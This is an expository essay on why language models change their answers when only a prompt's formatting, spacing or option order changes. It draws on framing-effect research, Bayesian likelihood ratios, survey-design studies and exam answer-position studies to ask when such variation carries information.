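# Formatting and Answer-Order Sensitivity in Language Models as Information-Free Variation

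## Background: prompts, answers and two explanations of framing effects

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers fit it to a very large body of writing and then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A prompt is the text that a user supplies. Two prompts can differ in wording or only in format, such as the spacing, separators, capitalization, or style of the symbols that label a list of answers. Language models sometimes answer differently when only the format changes or when the same answer options appear in another order, even though a person would usually read both prompts as the same question.

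People often choose differently when someone describes the same facts in different words. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and language models show it too. Some researchers regard a model's framing effects as reasonable inference about what the user wants, while others regard them as a sign that the model has no settled answer. A line break or a bracket seems to reveal nothing about what anyone wants, so researchers can change one to see how much a model's answers vary without any such inference.

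### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. Tokens are chunks of text from a fixed list, often a whole word with the space before it, sometimes a word fragment or a punctuation mark. A program called the tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model then assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, point out that the process is the same when the prompt calls for a single category name or a number. The model has no internal table of classes and produces the label by predicting tokens.

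A single space can matter because it changes how a prompt is split into tokens. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave a probability of 0.98 to the token for "one" with a space in front of it, which begins "one-eyed man is king". When the researchers added a space to the end of the prompt, the tokenizer made that space a separate token, so the proverb could continue only with a different token, "one" without a space. Its probability was 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. The most probable continuation now began with "ills".

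Vieira and colleagues treat this as a mistake in how software passes characters to the model, so it would be odd to read it as a judgement about the user. They correct it with an algorithm that accounts for all the token sequences compatible with the typed characters. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) also finds the mistake in ordinary use of languages where spaces do not reliably separate units of meaning, and reports markedly worse continuations there. But the correction applies only to the end of the prompt. A bracket or a line break in the middle is a real difference in the text, and even a model that handled every character properly could assign different probabilities after "(A)" than after "A."

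With a multiple-choice question, a researcher also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. The way of taking an answer from a model is the readout. One common readout uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Suppose that a model gives 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.05 to D, and spreads the other 0.40 over words such as "The". The researcher records A, the most probable label. To express the model's confidence, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of model reliability, divides by the total for the labels alone:

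$$\hat{p}_{\text{norm}}(\ell^*) = \frac{P(\ell^*)}{\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell)}$$

Here $\ell^*$ is the predicted label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of valid labels among the most probable tokens. In the example, the result is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5.

The alternative is to let the model generate text and then search it for an answer. The program in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* accepts the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid letter. Otherwise, it searches backward through the lines for a letter standing alone.

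These readouts can disagree about the same reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where the first token, "A", is a valid label but the wrong one. When *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two methods on models trained to follow instructions, first-token probabilities often misrepresented the written answer. They were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. Some of the format sensitivity in studies that used first-token probabilities may therefore come from the readout, and a user who read the model's text would have seen less of it. The problem is worse for a reasoning model because its first token comes before the extended reasoning that precedes its answer.

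### One question in three versions

Suppose that a researcher puts this question to a model:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A version with different separators keeps every word and the order of the answers:

```
Question - Which planet has the shortest year?
A) Venus | B) Mercury | C) Mars | D) Earth
Answer -
```

A version with the options reversed keeps the original separators:

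```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Earth
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Venus
Answer:
```

The letters are the option labels. An answer's position is its place in the list, whatever its label. Mercury is labeled B and comes second in the original list, but is labeled C and comes third after the reversal. If the model replies B to the original list and C to the reversed one, it has chosen Mercury both times. If it replies B both times, it has switched from Mercury to Mars, and its answer has flipped. A flip is always a change in the content of the answer. The flip rate is the share of questions with a flip. Reversing the list changes each answer's label and position together, so this example cannot show which of them a model responds to.

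Published tests do not always separate format from wording this clearly. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) starts from a similar template whose opening describes the model as "a very helpful AI assistant", and some variants replace "helpful" with "smart" or "friendly". Few readers would say this changes the question, but changing a word can give the model a hint in a way that changing a bracket cannot.

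A small formatting change would seldom flip the answer to an easy question. If a model gives the answer "Mercury" a probability of 0.95, a new separator that lowers that by 0.05 would not change the answer. The same drop would flip the answer to a question whose top two answers have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. Barrie and colleagues use this to explain why small rephrasings change labels mostly on borderline items, where several labels are plausible. A flip rate therefore depends on how many borderline items a set of questions contains, as well as on how strongly the model reacts to the change.

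### Sampling, rounding and the prompt itself

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, usually because of random sampling, so a changed answer alone is not evidence of sensitivity to format. Most chat services draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If Mercury has a probability of 0.7 and Venus 0.3, plain sampling will produce Venus in about three runs out of ten.

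Repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different texts even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order varies with the number of requests the server is handling at the time. After the team rewrote the calculations to use a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

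Rounding affects token probabilities most when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several models and types of processor and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 and 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When answers are nearly tied, either rounding or a change of format can therefore change which one the model gives, and a researcher who runs each version of a prompt only once cannot tell which of the two was responsible.

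The effects of changing a prompt are separate from both kinds of noise. A deterministic model always returns the same text for the same prompt, but it can return different text if the prompt changes by even a single bracket. Neither the Thinking Machines fix nor averaging over thousands of samples would remove any format effect. The researchers read GPT-2's probabilities directly, so chance played no part in its trouble with the trailing space.

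### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine a disease outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 per cent chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

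If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems effectively identical and people's answers to them inconsistent. They later argued that any theory of rational choice must assume that equivalent descriptions lead to the same decision.

Language models show similar shifts. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models as advisers on high-stakes decisions. Describing outcomes as gains or losses changed the advice of all seven, though by very different amounts. In a follow-up with three of the models, the effect was equally large when conversational paraphrases replaced the fixed templates. The study also ran each prompt three times and found much more disagreement between the gain and loss versions than between repeated runs. Sampling and rounding therefore cannot be the whole cause, but the comparison does not show how much the advice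 would have changed if the prompts had differed only in something as trivial as a separator.

The disease problem is a risky test for a model because it is so famous. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave it to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, with and without naming the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the certain option 99.4 per cent of the time under gains and 37.5 per cent under losses. When the prompt did not, the model almost always took the certain option in both versions, so the effect nearly disappeared. Recall of the textbook result cannot fully explain this, because naming the experiment produced an even larger effect on newly invented scenarios. The model may have learned, more generally, what a framing experiment is supposed to show. If so, the result would be weak evidence of how it reads a user's wording.

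### The intent explanation and the instability explanation

According to the intent explanation, a model responds to framing because wording is evidence of what the user wants. *Framing Effects*, a reference entry by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, notes that people are more likely to quote a research team's success rate if the team impresses them and its failure rate if it does not, even when the figures match. The two descriptions are logically equivalent but convey different information, so a listener who thinks better of the team with the "success" rate is using real evidence. Developers want models to pick up such cues. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, and notes that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be hoping for several. A user who describes a decision in terms of deaths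 may likewise be signalling which outcome to avoid, and advice that follows that signal would be good advice. However, Sher and McKenzie argue this only for descriptions of a single attribute, and leave open whether it extends to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, such as the disease problem.

According to the instability explanation, a model responds to framing because it has no settled answer or goal that survives rewording. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue this about agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act. The underlying model keeps no record between conversations, its outputs vary from run to run, and seemingly trivial changes of phrasing can change its responses substantially. On their account, subtle cues in the text can alter even an agent's goals and plans, which makes it doubtful that there is one persisting agent. A framing effect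 would then be another example of this sensitivity to wording. However, instability alone does not easily explain why framing effects have a direction. It might scatter advice, but in the three-model follow-up of *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, loss wording on average moved advice towards risk. Defenders can reply that a model could learn a consistent association between loss words and gambles from its training text without inferring anything about the user.

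Which explanation is right affects whether anyone can say what a model is trying to do. Observers infer goals by finding beliefs and desires that together explain behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this works tolerably for animals, whose drives are fairly well known, but poorly for language models, because both their beliefs and their goals are uncertain and many combinations fit the same behaviour. If the intent explanation is right, a model that recommends the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other can have a single goal, to give users what they want, and form a different belief about what that is from each wording. If the instability explanation is right, each recommendation shows only what the model does with that wording, and a test that finds it cautious or honest may not predict how it behaves when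 someone phrases the situation differently.

Even a correct inference about the user does not justify every change of answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) would let implicit cues change a model's tone and style, but would require explicit instructions to change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. Similarly, *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) says that a model analyzing data should change its estimate when the data or the question changes, but not when the prompt merely reveals which result the user would prefer.

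In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) offer one way to make the dispute measurable. By their definition, a model understands intent if prompts with the same purpose produce the same distribution of responses and prompts with different purposes produce different ones. They split the variation in a model's responses into a share due to purpose, a share due to phrasing, and a remainder that persists when the prompt stays the same. Among the five LLaMA and Gemma models they tested, the larger ones usually had a greater share due to purpose, though the gains were uneven.

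The method requires someone to decide beforehand which prompts have the same purpose, which is what people dispute about framing effects. Someone who thinks that talk of deaths signals a different concern will say the two disease problems have different purposes and count the shift in answers as understanding, while a critic will say they have the same purpose and count the shift as noise. Both could seemingly agree that changing the separator or answer order leaves the purpose the same, so it is worth asking how much a model's answers change when there is nothing to infer.

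## What it means for a change to carry no information

A speaker can state the same fact in many ways. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and it is twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. These descriptions are logically equivalent, which means that if one is true, the others must be too. Most framing research has relied on this standard, and a reader can usually check it by reading the sentences.

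Sameness of meaning is a stricter standard, because two phrases with the same meaning should be interchangeable inside a longer sentence. The two versions of the disease problem fail that test. Geurts (2011) pointed out that "It's good that 200 people will be saved" does not mean the same as "It's good that 400 people will die". McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, discuss this argument but doubt that a difference in meaning matters for rational choice unless it also gives the listener different information.

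Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a standard that takes the speaker into account. Two descriptions are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker using one instead of the other. Otherwise, the speaker's choice of description has leaked information. This is the standard that matters for a baseline, because the intent explanation concerns what a model can learn from the way a user puts things.

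Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that two descriptions can give a listener different information, and so need not lead to the same decision, even when whatever follows from one also follows from the other. The listener learns that a speaker chose to state the fact in a particular way. A doctor who says "15 per cent die" could have said "85 per cent survive", and whatever led the doctor to pick one figure may be worth knowing.

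### What a choice of description reveals

Sher and McKenzie tested this with dice. Each participant rolled a die six times and then described the result. The dice had either five black sides and one white or five white sides and one black, and the researchers had secretly weighted them so that the same result could come up with either kind. Among participants who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83 per cent described the result by the number of blacks if black was the rarer color on their die, but only 36 per cent did so if black was the more common color. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would expect from their die, which in this case was the rarer one. The expected level is called a reference point. Someone who heard only "black three out of six times" could make a fair guess about which die the speaker had rolled.

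Listeners pick up such clues. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants had one full glass of water and one empty glass. The researchers asked them to pour water from one to the other and then to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Participants chose the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they had not realized the experiment was about how they interpreted the phrase.

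Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether inferences of this kind can produce a framing effect by themselves in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. They asked students to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. Students who read that a player had made 40 per cent of his shots rated him at 4.93 out of 10, while those who read that he had missed 60 per cent rated him at 3.42. A second set of students read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores. Their average estimate was 42 per cent after "made" and 49 per cent after "missed". The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student, and these new students all read that the player had made 40 per cent of his shots and missed 60 per cent. Those given an estimate from a "made" reader rated him at 5.50, while those given one from a "missed" reader rated him at 4.46.

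So the inference was enough to produce an effect, though its standardized size was about half that of the ordinary framing effect (0.40 against 0.81). That difference was not statistically significant, but it leaves open the possibility that something else, such as the pleasant associations of the word "made", also contributes to the ordinary effect.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Bayes' theorem turns information equivalence into a test with numbers. Suppose that a user has one of two intents, $I_1$ or $I_2$, and that a prompt arrives in version $v$. Then:

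$$\frac{P(I_1 \mid v)}{P(I_2 \mid v)} = \frac{P(I_1)}{P(I_2)} \times \frac{P(v \mid I_1)}{P(v \mid I_2)}$$

The left side is the odds of the two intents after the reader has seen the version, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often users with each intent would write that version. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change. A change from one version to another is information-free if the ratio is 1 for both.

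How common a version is doesn't affect whether it carries information about what the user wants. Suppose one user in a thousand puts a double bar between options, and the rate is the same among users who want caution and users who want boldness. The double bar is surprising, but it is no evidence of which of the two a user wants.

Few ratios in real life will be exactly 1, so it helps to know how much a small departure matters. A ratio of 1.1 moves a belief of 50 per cent to about 52 per cent. That might tip a choice between two nearly tied answers, but it cannot justify a large change of mind. Moving a belief from 30 per cent to 70 per cent takes a ratio of about 5.4:

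$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.3/0.7} \approx 5.4$$

A separator would justify such a shift only if users with one intent typed it more than five times as often as users with the other. In the dice example, hearing "black" is a real clue. It favors the die with one black side by 83 to 36, a ratio of about 2.3, and raises belief in that die from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much the wording of the disease problem might reveal about a speaker's preference. Sher and McKenzie showed people both programmes with their outcomes described in full, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described its outcome in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who began with even odds should be about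 63 per cent confident that the speaker preferred the certain programme after hearing "saved", and about 27 per cent confident after hearing "die".

That is a sizeable leak, but it comes only from the description of the certain programme. Most participants described the gamble by both its possible outcomes, whichever programme they preferred, whereas the original problem describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. McKenzie and colleagues still regard leakage as unproven for problems of this kind. They think an explanation by leakage has to show that whatever leads speakers to choose a description also justifies the listener's response to it.

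### Evidence of the answer, the intent or the document

The formula works for any pair of hypotheses, so a claim that a version of a prompt carries information is incomplete until someone says what the information is about. The version could be evidence about which answer is right, what the user wants, or what kind of document the text is and who wrote it.

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, gives an example of a description that provides information, but not about the quality being judged. A customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that it is by Givenchy, a brand she admires. If the shop assistant then asks about the fit of "the Givenchy one", the customer learns who made the dress. She learns nothing about its fit, because she has already tried it on, so if she now rates the fit higher, she does so out of snobbery.

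Layout is often good evidence of a document's type. Lettered options under a formal question suggest an exam, and language models are trained on many exams. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, and why. The smallest models' explanations mostly referred to formatting or artificial-looking details. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) summarizes work by Devbunova (2026) on probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages mainly tracked the format. Both findings concern much larger differences than a bracket in place of a full stop, so they do not show that a small change of separator makes a model treat the prompt as a different type of document.

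A model can hold a strong belief about the document without drawing a conclusion about the user. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scores the two separately when it examines a model's written reasoning. A model that remarks that a question looks like an exam item has not necessarily concluded that the user is testing it, since people paste exam questions into chat windows for many reasons.

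Evidence about the document can still affect a model's answer. Suppose that in a model's training data, quizzes with ragged spacing contained more wrong answers than other quizzes. A model that only continues documents would then be right to give wrong answers more probability when it sees ragged spacing. But the spacing would not be evidence about which planet has the shortest year or whether the user wants a wrong answer, so a model meant to help the user should ignore it. For a change to count as information-free, the likelihood ratio must be 1 for what the user wants and for which answer is right, but it can differ from 1 for the kind of document.

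The probabilities in the ratio describe how users actually behave, regardless of what a model has learned about them. A model could have learned a false association between a separator and cautious users, and so mistakenly infer a user's intent from the separator. The change would still be information-free.

### Why random assignment does not settle the matter

A participant in an experiment can reasonably treat the wording of a prompt as informative even when the experimenter chose it by tossing a coin. The toss doesn't depend on what the user wants, which seems to guarantee a ratio of 1, and McKenzie and colleagues agree that random assignment makes descriptions uninformative within an experiment. But the participant doesn't know about the coin, and in everyday life speakers choose their words for reasons. A model that receives a single prompt is in the same position.

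Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show how this can lead an experiment astray. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the usual amount. When they had the model fill in details that the prompt left out, it gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product when the current price was higher. This was a reasonable guess, since prices move together in real shops, but it meant the researchers were changing several things at once. As the price increased, the model's willingness to buy first rose and then fell, whereas demand among about 1,000 human respondents fell.

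To fix this, they described the experiment in the prompt, which improved the results for every model they tested. Similarly, a researcher could tell a model that the separators in a question were chosen at random. If the model had been treating the separator as a clue about the user, it would then have a reason to stop.

Similar attempts with people have had mixed results. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the description reduced the framing effect only some of the time, although the effect shrank consistently when speaker and listener had competing interests. People may keep drawing the usual inference out of habit when it no longer applies, or part of the effect may never have been an inference. The same two explanations would be possible for a model that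 kept responding to separators after such a warning.

Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a changed answer to the changed version. Whether the version carried information depends on how people choose between versions outside the experiment. *Framing Effects* notes that finding this out takes empirical study of how speakers communicate. For separators, such a study would collect prompts from users whose aims the researcher already knew and count how often each separator appeared. Without those counts, the case for a ratio near 1 rests on a judgement about why people use the separators they do. Most users probably type a colon after "Question" out of habit or use a template that includes one, and it is hard to think of an aim that would make them prefer a dash.

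### Why paraphrases are weaker candidates than spacing

Many studies of prompt sensitivity reword the prompt instead of changing its layout. Rewording is less likely to be information-free, because listeners expect speakers to have reasons for their words. Something a speaker suggests without stating is called an implicature, and listeners work it out by asking why the speaker chose that wording.

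*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade other models' output. One of its prompts asks whether a response is "understandable", and a paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". The longer wording may suggest that being understandable is not quite enough, and a grader who picks up on this will apply a higher standard, even though the two questions seem to ask for the same thing. The paper makes similar points about other rewordings. Spelling out what each score means draws attention to the scale, and "You are an expert evaluator" conveys a different level of authority from "Act as a judge".

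The paper's results suggest that implicature explains at most part of the models' disagreement across paraphrases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the models' grades agreed at 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Across paraphrases, the main figure was 0.24, although the paper's breakdown by model and task averages 0.40. Ten human annotators using the same paraphrases reached 0.80. If the rewordings had carried much information about the task, the annotators should have responded to it too. Most of the models' disagreement therefore looks like instability, but the comparison cannot separate instability from the effect of whatever the rewordings did convey. Some of the paraphrases also changed the layout, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

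In a separate check, three annotators rated whether the two prompts in each pair described the same task. The average score was 76 out of 100. This is somewhat reassuring, but Fisher objects to side-by-side tests of this kind because someone comparing two descriptions may interpret them differently from someone who sees only one and has to act on it. A reader could agree that "understandable" and "clear and easy to comprehend" mean the same thing, and still grade more strictly after seeing only the second.

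A change that keeps every word the same can still carry information, because word order can also create an implicature. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" and "Boys are just as good as girls at math" both state that the two groups are equal, but each presents the group named second as the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 people read a short report containing one kind of sentence or the other and then say who was naturally better at math. Most participants said those sentences had influenced them. Among the 29 per cent who did not, 77 per cent chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35 per cent did when girls were. Among those who did, the figures were 51 and 29 per cent. Participants who did better on a separate test of spotting this kind of suggestion were more likely to choose the group presented as the standard, as one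 would expect if they were drawing an inference.

Spacing and separators convey much less to a reader than word choice does. A second space after a colon has no conventional meaning, and a reader who noticed it would be more likely to suspect a typo than a hint. It is therefore usually easier to argue that an extra space carries no information than to argue the same for a synonym. But some layouts do carry meaning, as they can in surveys and in messages to patients, so a researcher has to justify each change separately.

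### What counts as noise

If a change carries no information, any response to it is noise, meaning that it reflects nothing about what the user wants. Such noise can be systematic. A bathroom scale on carpet may read two kilograms too high every morning, but the error is unrelated to the person standing on it. Similarly, a model might choose the second option more often whenever the labels have round brackets. This effect would have a consistent direction and would persist at temperature 0, since it would not depend on sampling or rounding. A consistent direction is therefore not enough to show that a framing effect comes from the model inferring something about the user.

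Noise is not always a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a rational person's preferences can have gaps. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind, and can rationally accept $14 for it one day and refuse the same offer the next. Similarly, a model with no settled ranking of two acceptable options makes no error by choosing one when the prompt uses a colon and the other when it uses a dash. This argument doesn't apply when the question has a right answer.

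## Layouts and answer orders that do carry information

A questionnaire's layout, like its wording, can affect people's answers. Norbert Schwarz (1996) called survey respondents "cooperative communicators". They treat the questionnaire as the researcher's half of a conversation. Since the researcher isn't there to explain it, they look for guidance in the spacing, lines and boxes.

In *Visual Design, Order Effects, and Respondent Characteristics in a Self-Administered Survey*, Stern, Dillman and Smyth (2007) tested several layouts in a mail survey of 1,315 households. Respondents given a two-inch-high box for an open-ended answer wrote 17.2 words on average, compared with 15.0 for those given a one-inch-high box. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but earlier studies had found that bigger boxes lead to longer answers. A respondent can reasonably guess from a bigger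 box that the researcher wants more detail.

Another layout change in the same survey is harder to explain as inference, and probably affected answers by confusing people. Respondents rated how much local groups improved the quality of life, from 1 for "a lot" to 5 for "not at all". Some marked a point on a printed scale, while others wrote a number in a box. The average rating was 2.16 with the scale and 2.48 with the box, and "don't know" answers rose from 11 to 24 per cent. People with only a box probably forgot which end of the scale was which.

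### Five rules of thumb for reading a survey

Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2004) proposed five rules of thumb that people use to interpret the layout of a survey question: the middle option is the typical one, the leftmost or top option starts a logical sequence, the top option is the most desirable, items close together are related, and options that look alike are close in meaning.

In *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021) describe and repeat two of the original experiments. One used a scale running from "far too much" through "about the right amount" to "far too little", followed by "don't know" and "no opinion". When all seven options appeared as one continuous list, the visual middle was "too little". A blank space or a line before the last two options moved the visual middle back to "about the right amount". Without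 this division, answers to most questions in the original experiment shifted towards the visual middle.

A separator can carry information by showing which options belong to the scale. This matters to respondents who expect the middle of a scale to be the typical answer. Without the line, that expectation misleads them, because the two extra options accidentally shift the middle of the list away from the middle of the scale.

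The other experiment scrambled the order of an agree–disagree scale. People took longer to answer the more illogical the order was. They also chose "it depends" more often when it was in the middle of the scale than at the top or bottom, perhaps because its position showed that it was the midpoint.

Höhne and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 131 people as they answered these questions. People looked at the options more often and for longer when the order was scrambled, which supports the rule about logical order. Support for "middle means typical" was weaker. In the undivided list, people looked longer at "too little" than at "about the right amount", but "too little" got the most attention and the most answers in every version. Attention did not shift significantly towards that side of the scale. With only 41 to 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest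 effect.

### Why people favor the last option they hear

Many lists have no natural order. A pollster who asks whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem could put either first, and it is hard to see what a respondent could learn from the order. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments with two-option questions of this kind, which Gallup ran by telephone between 1995 and 2000. Gallup read the options in one order to a random half of respondents and in the reverse order to the rest.

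Options gained an average of 2.2 percentage points when they came last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19 per cent of the experiments, and the first option had one in fewer than 2 per cent.

Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. On the telephone, hearing the second option interrupts a listener's thoughts about the first, so listeners are most likely to consider the last option. On paper, people start at the top and may stop at the first answer they can accept, and researchers do often find that respondents favor the earlier options in written lists. This reversal is difficult to explain as inference, because someone who thought that the pollster had listed the more important problem first should favor the same option on paper and by telephone.

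Other patterns in the data suggest limited effort. The effect was larger for questions that were hard to understand or came later in the interview. It averaged 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school but only 0.6 among those with some college education. Age fits the explanation less well. People aged 65 and over were no more affected than younger people, although working memory declines at about that age.

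Human order effects seem to have at least two causes. On a rating scale, position helps show what an option means. In an unordered pair, position seems to matter mainly because people don't give both options equal thought, so most of that effect counts as noise.

### Where quiz writers put the right answer

In an exam, an answer's position can be evidence of whether it is right. *Guess where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that people who write a single multiple-choice question put the correct answer in a middle position up to three or four times as often as at either end. Test takers who guess also favor the middle.

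This could justify a change of answer. Suppose that a quiz writer favors the middle by three to one. With four options, the correct answer is then in each middle position 37.5 per cent of the time and in each end position 12.5 per cent of the time. A reader who thinks Mercury is twice as likely as Venus to be right, and sees Mercury listed first and Venus second, should update as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{Mercury})}{P(\text{Venus})} = \frac{2}{1} \times \frac{0.125}{0.375} = \frac{2}{3}$$

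Venus is now the better guess. If the reader had started at 19 to 1 in favor of Mercury, the odds would still be more than 6 to 1, and the position should not change the answer. A preference for the middle can therefore justify changing an answer only when the reader is fairly unsure.

How a researcher reorders the list also matters. Reversing four options swaps the first with the last and the second with the third, so middle options stay in the middle and end options stay at the ends. A reader who relied only on the middle rule would have no reason to change an answer after a reversal, but might have one after a random shuffle.

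The order of wrong answers also follows a pattern. *The Position of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Test Items* (2021) examined 8,800 five-option questions from Chile's university entrance exams. The most tempting wrong answer was most often third, while wrong answers that hardly anyone chose were most often last. The study measured how tempting an answer was by how many students chose it, which could itself depend on position. But the pattern held under a stricter definition designed to rule this out. A plausible explanation is that question writers list wrong answers in the order they think of them, and they think of the most tempting ones first. If so, the order of an unshuffled list reflects how its author came up with the wrong answers.

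Professional test makers remove most of the preference for middle positions, but their method sometimes creates new clues. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, showed that the producers of the SAT, a US college admissions test, balanced the positions of correct answers instead of randomizing them. Across ten real tests, the correct answer was never in the same position more than three times in a row, although chance would have produced about seven longer runs. A student could use this by answering the questions they knew, counting how often they had chosen each position, and choosing the least-used one for every remaining question. In simulations, this added 10 to 16 points to verbal scores. This strategy requires seeing many questions from the same section, so it would not help a model that receives them one at a time.

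If the correct answer's position is truly random, any guess among $k$ options has a $1/k$ chance of being right, whatever the guesser's strategy. But a model that receives a shuffled question usually cannot tell that it was shuffled. *Does the Response Options Placement Provide Clues to the Correct Answers* (2022), a review of earlier studies, found that correct answers are often unevenly distributed across positions, so a model trained on exams could have learned a real regularity. Reordering a quiz's options can therefore carry information about the answer, but not about what the user wants, which is presumably the right answer in either order.

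### White space and tone in messages from patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. They used 61 AI-generated cancer cases with patient questions and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

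For the white-space change, a script inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at a random 1.5 per cent of positions in the text. With the added white space, advice about managing at home changed 6.4 percentage points more often than when the models answered the original message again. The excess was 0.9 points for advice about visiting a clinician and 0.3 points for advice about tests and other resources, the latter not statistically significant.

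A language model rewrote the messages to change their tone. The "uncertain" version added phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and the "colorful" version added exclamations such as "Oh god". The uncertain tone changed advice about managing at home 9.8 points more often than repetition did, and the colorful tone 12.9 points more often. The colorful tone also clearly affected advice about visits (5.4 points) and resources (6.9 points), where white space had little effect.

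The wording results and the white-space results need different interpretations. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" has given weaker evidence of a rash than one who states it without hedging, and "Oh god" may indicate distress. A doctor could reasonably respond to either. White space may be evidence about the writer, though not about the rash. Gourabathina and colleagues intended it to represent patients who are less comfortable with technology or have limited English, as well as formatting errors in software.

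If the spaces did suggest that a patient was struggling to write, a good adviser might use simpler language, ask a question to check the details, or suggest a visit because the written exchange was unreliable. It is much harder to see why the adviser should be more likely to recommend home care, yet white space increased the rate at which models switched to that advice by 3.6 points. The study presents its results as evidence of general brittleness and does not claim that any one change reliably moves advice in a particular direction.

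The white-space change also has a problem, because the spaces could fall inside words, turning "developed" into "dev eloped", which few people would type. Breaking up words makes a message harder to read, so it can destroy information without adding any. The paper's printed example of the change also contains stray words, including "male" in a message from a female patient. This may be only a typesetting error, but if the models received such text, part of the white-space result is a response to contradictory information about the patient's sex. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a harmless extra space.

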